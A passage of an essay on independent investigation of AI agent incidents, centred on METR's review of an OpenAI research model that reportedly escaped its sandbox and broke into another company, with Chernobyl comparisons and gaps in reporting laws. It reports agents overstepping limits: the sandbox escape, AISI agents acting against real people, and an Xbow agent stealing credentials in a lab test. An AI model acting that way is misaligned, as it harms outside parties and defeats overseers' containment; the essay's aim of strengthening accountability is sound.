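OpenAI was more cooperative than these limits suggest. It first offered two days on site, then invited the investigators back twice when their data proved inadequate. Nine of its researchers spoke to them at some length. METR's report also contains evidence missing from OpenAI's own, including extensive quotations from the agents. One critic, in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complained that OpenAI's report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees'.

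There is still no account of the employees' reasoning. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI said that its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review and that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate the findings. Similarly, in 1986 INSAG had to judge the Chernobyl operators largely from what Soviet officials told it.

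METR had already proposed that companies log every case of serious misbehaviour by an agent and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A full investigation should explain what the agent was trying to do, which parts of its training encouraged this, and whether the company's remedy would work. METR had documented 44 cases at four leading developers in a report that May.

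That would require investigators to run the models themselves, question staff, read complete records and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expected such work to take weeks or months. In the Hugging Face case, it interviewed staff and received most of the relevant records, but not the main model or the training data.

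Some critics want investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, including a legal right to evidence and the freedom to publish without the company's consent. Chernobyl supports the demand for evidence, because Shteynberg's commission corrected the official account only after obtaining records that two institutes had refused to hand over. Companies would legitimately worry about trade secrets. OpenAI removed some details of the research model's training from METR's report for that reason. An investigator could keep such details confidential, as long as the company did not make the final decision about what counted as a secret.

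An investigator with these powers would also need to know that an accident had happened. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute pointed out in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (2026) that the breach would not have triggered a report under the AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. The Next Web adds that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model either. A legal duty to report would need to apply to models that a company never releases.

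Independence from the developer does not make a test safe. AISI has no model to sell, yet its agents acted against real people, and the contractor Irregular left Anthropic's test environments connected to the internet. The security firm Xbow told Axios that its agent once broke into a system and stole credentials after the firm forgot to switch on its safety controls in a lab test. Moving evaluations from OpenAI to organisations like these might make the results more believable, but the new testers would need containment at least as strong. AISI's accident is no argument against creating an accident investigator, because an investigator does not run the dangerous test.
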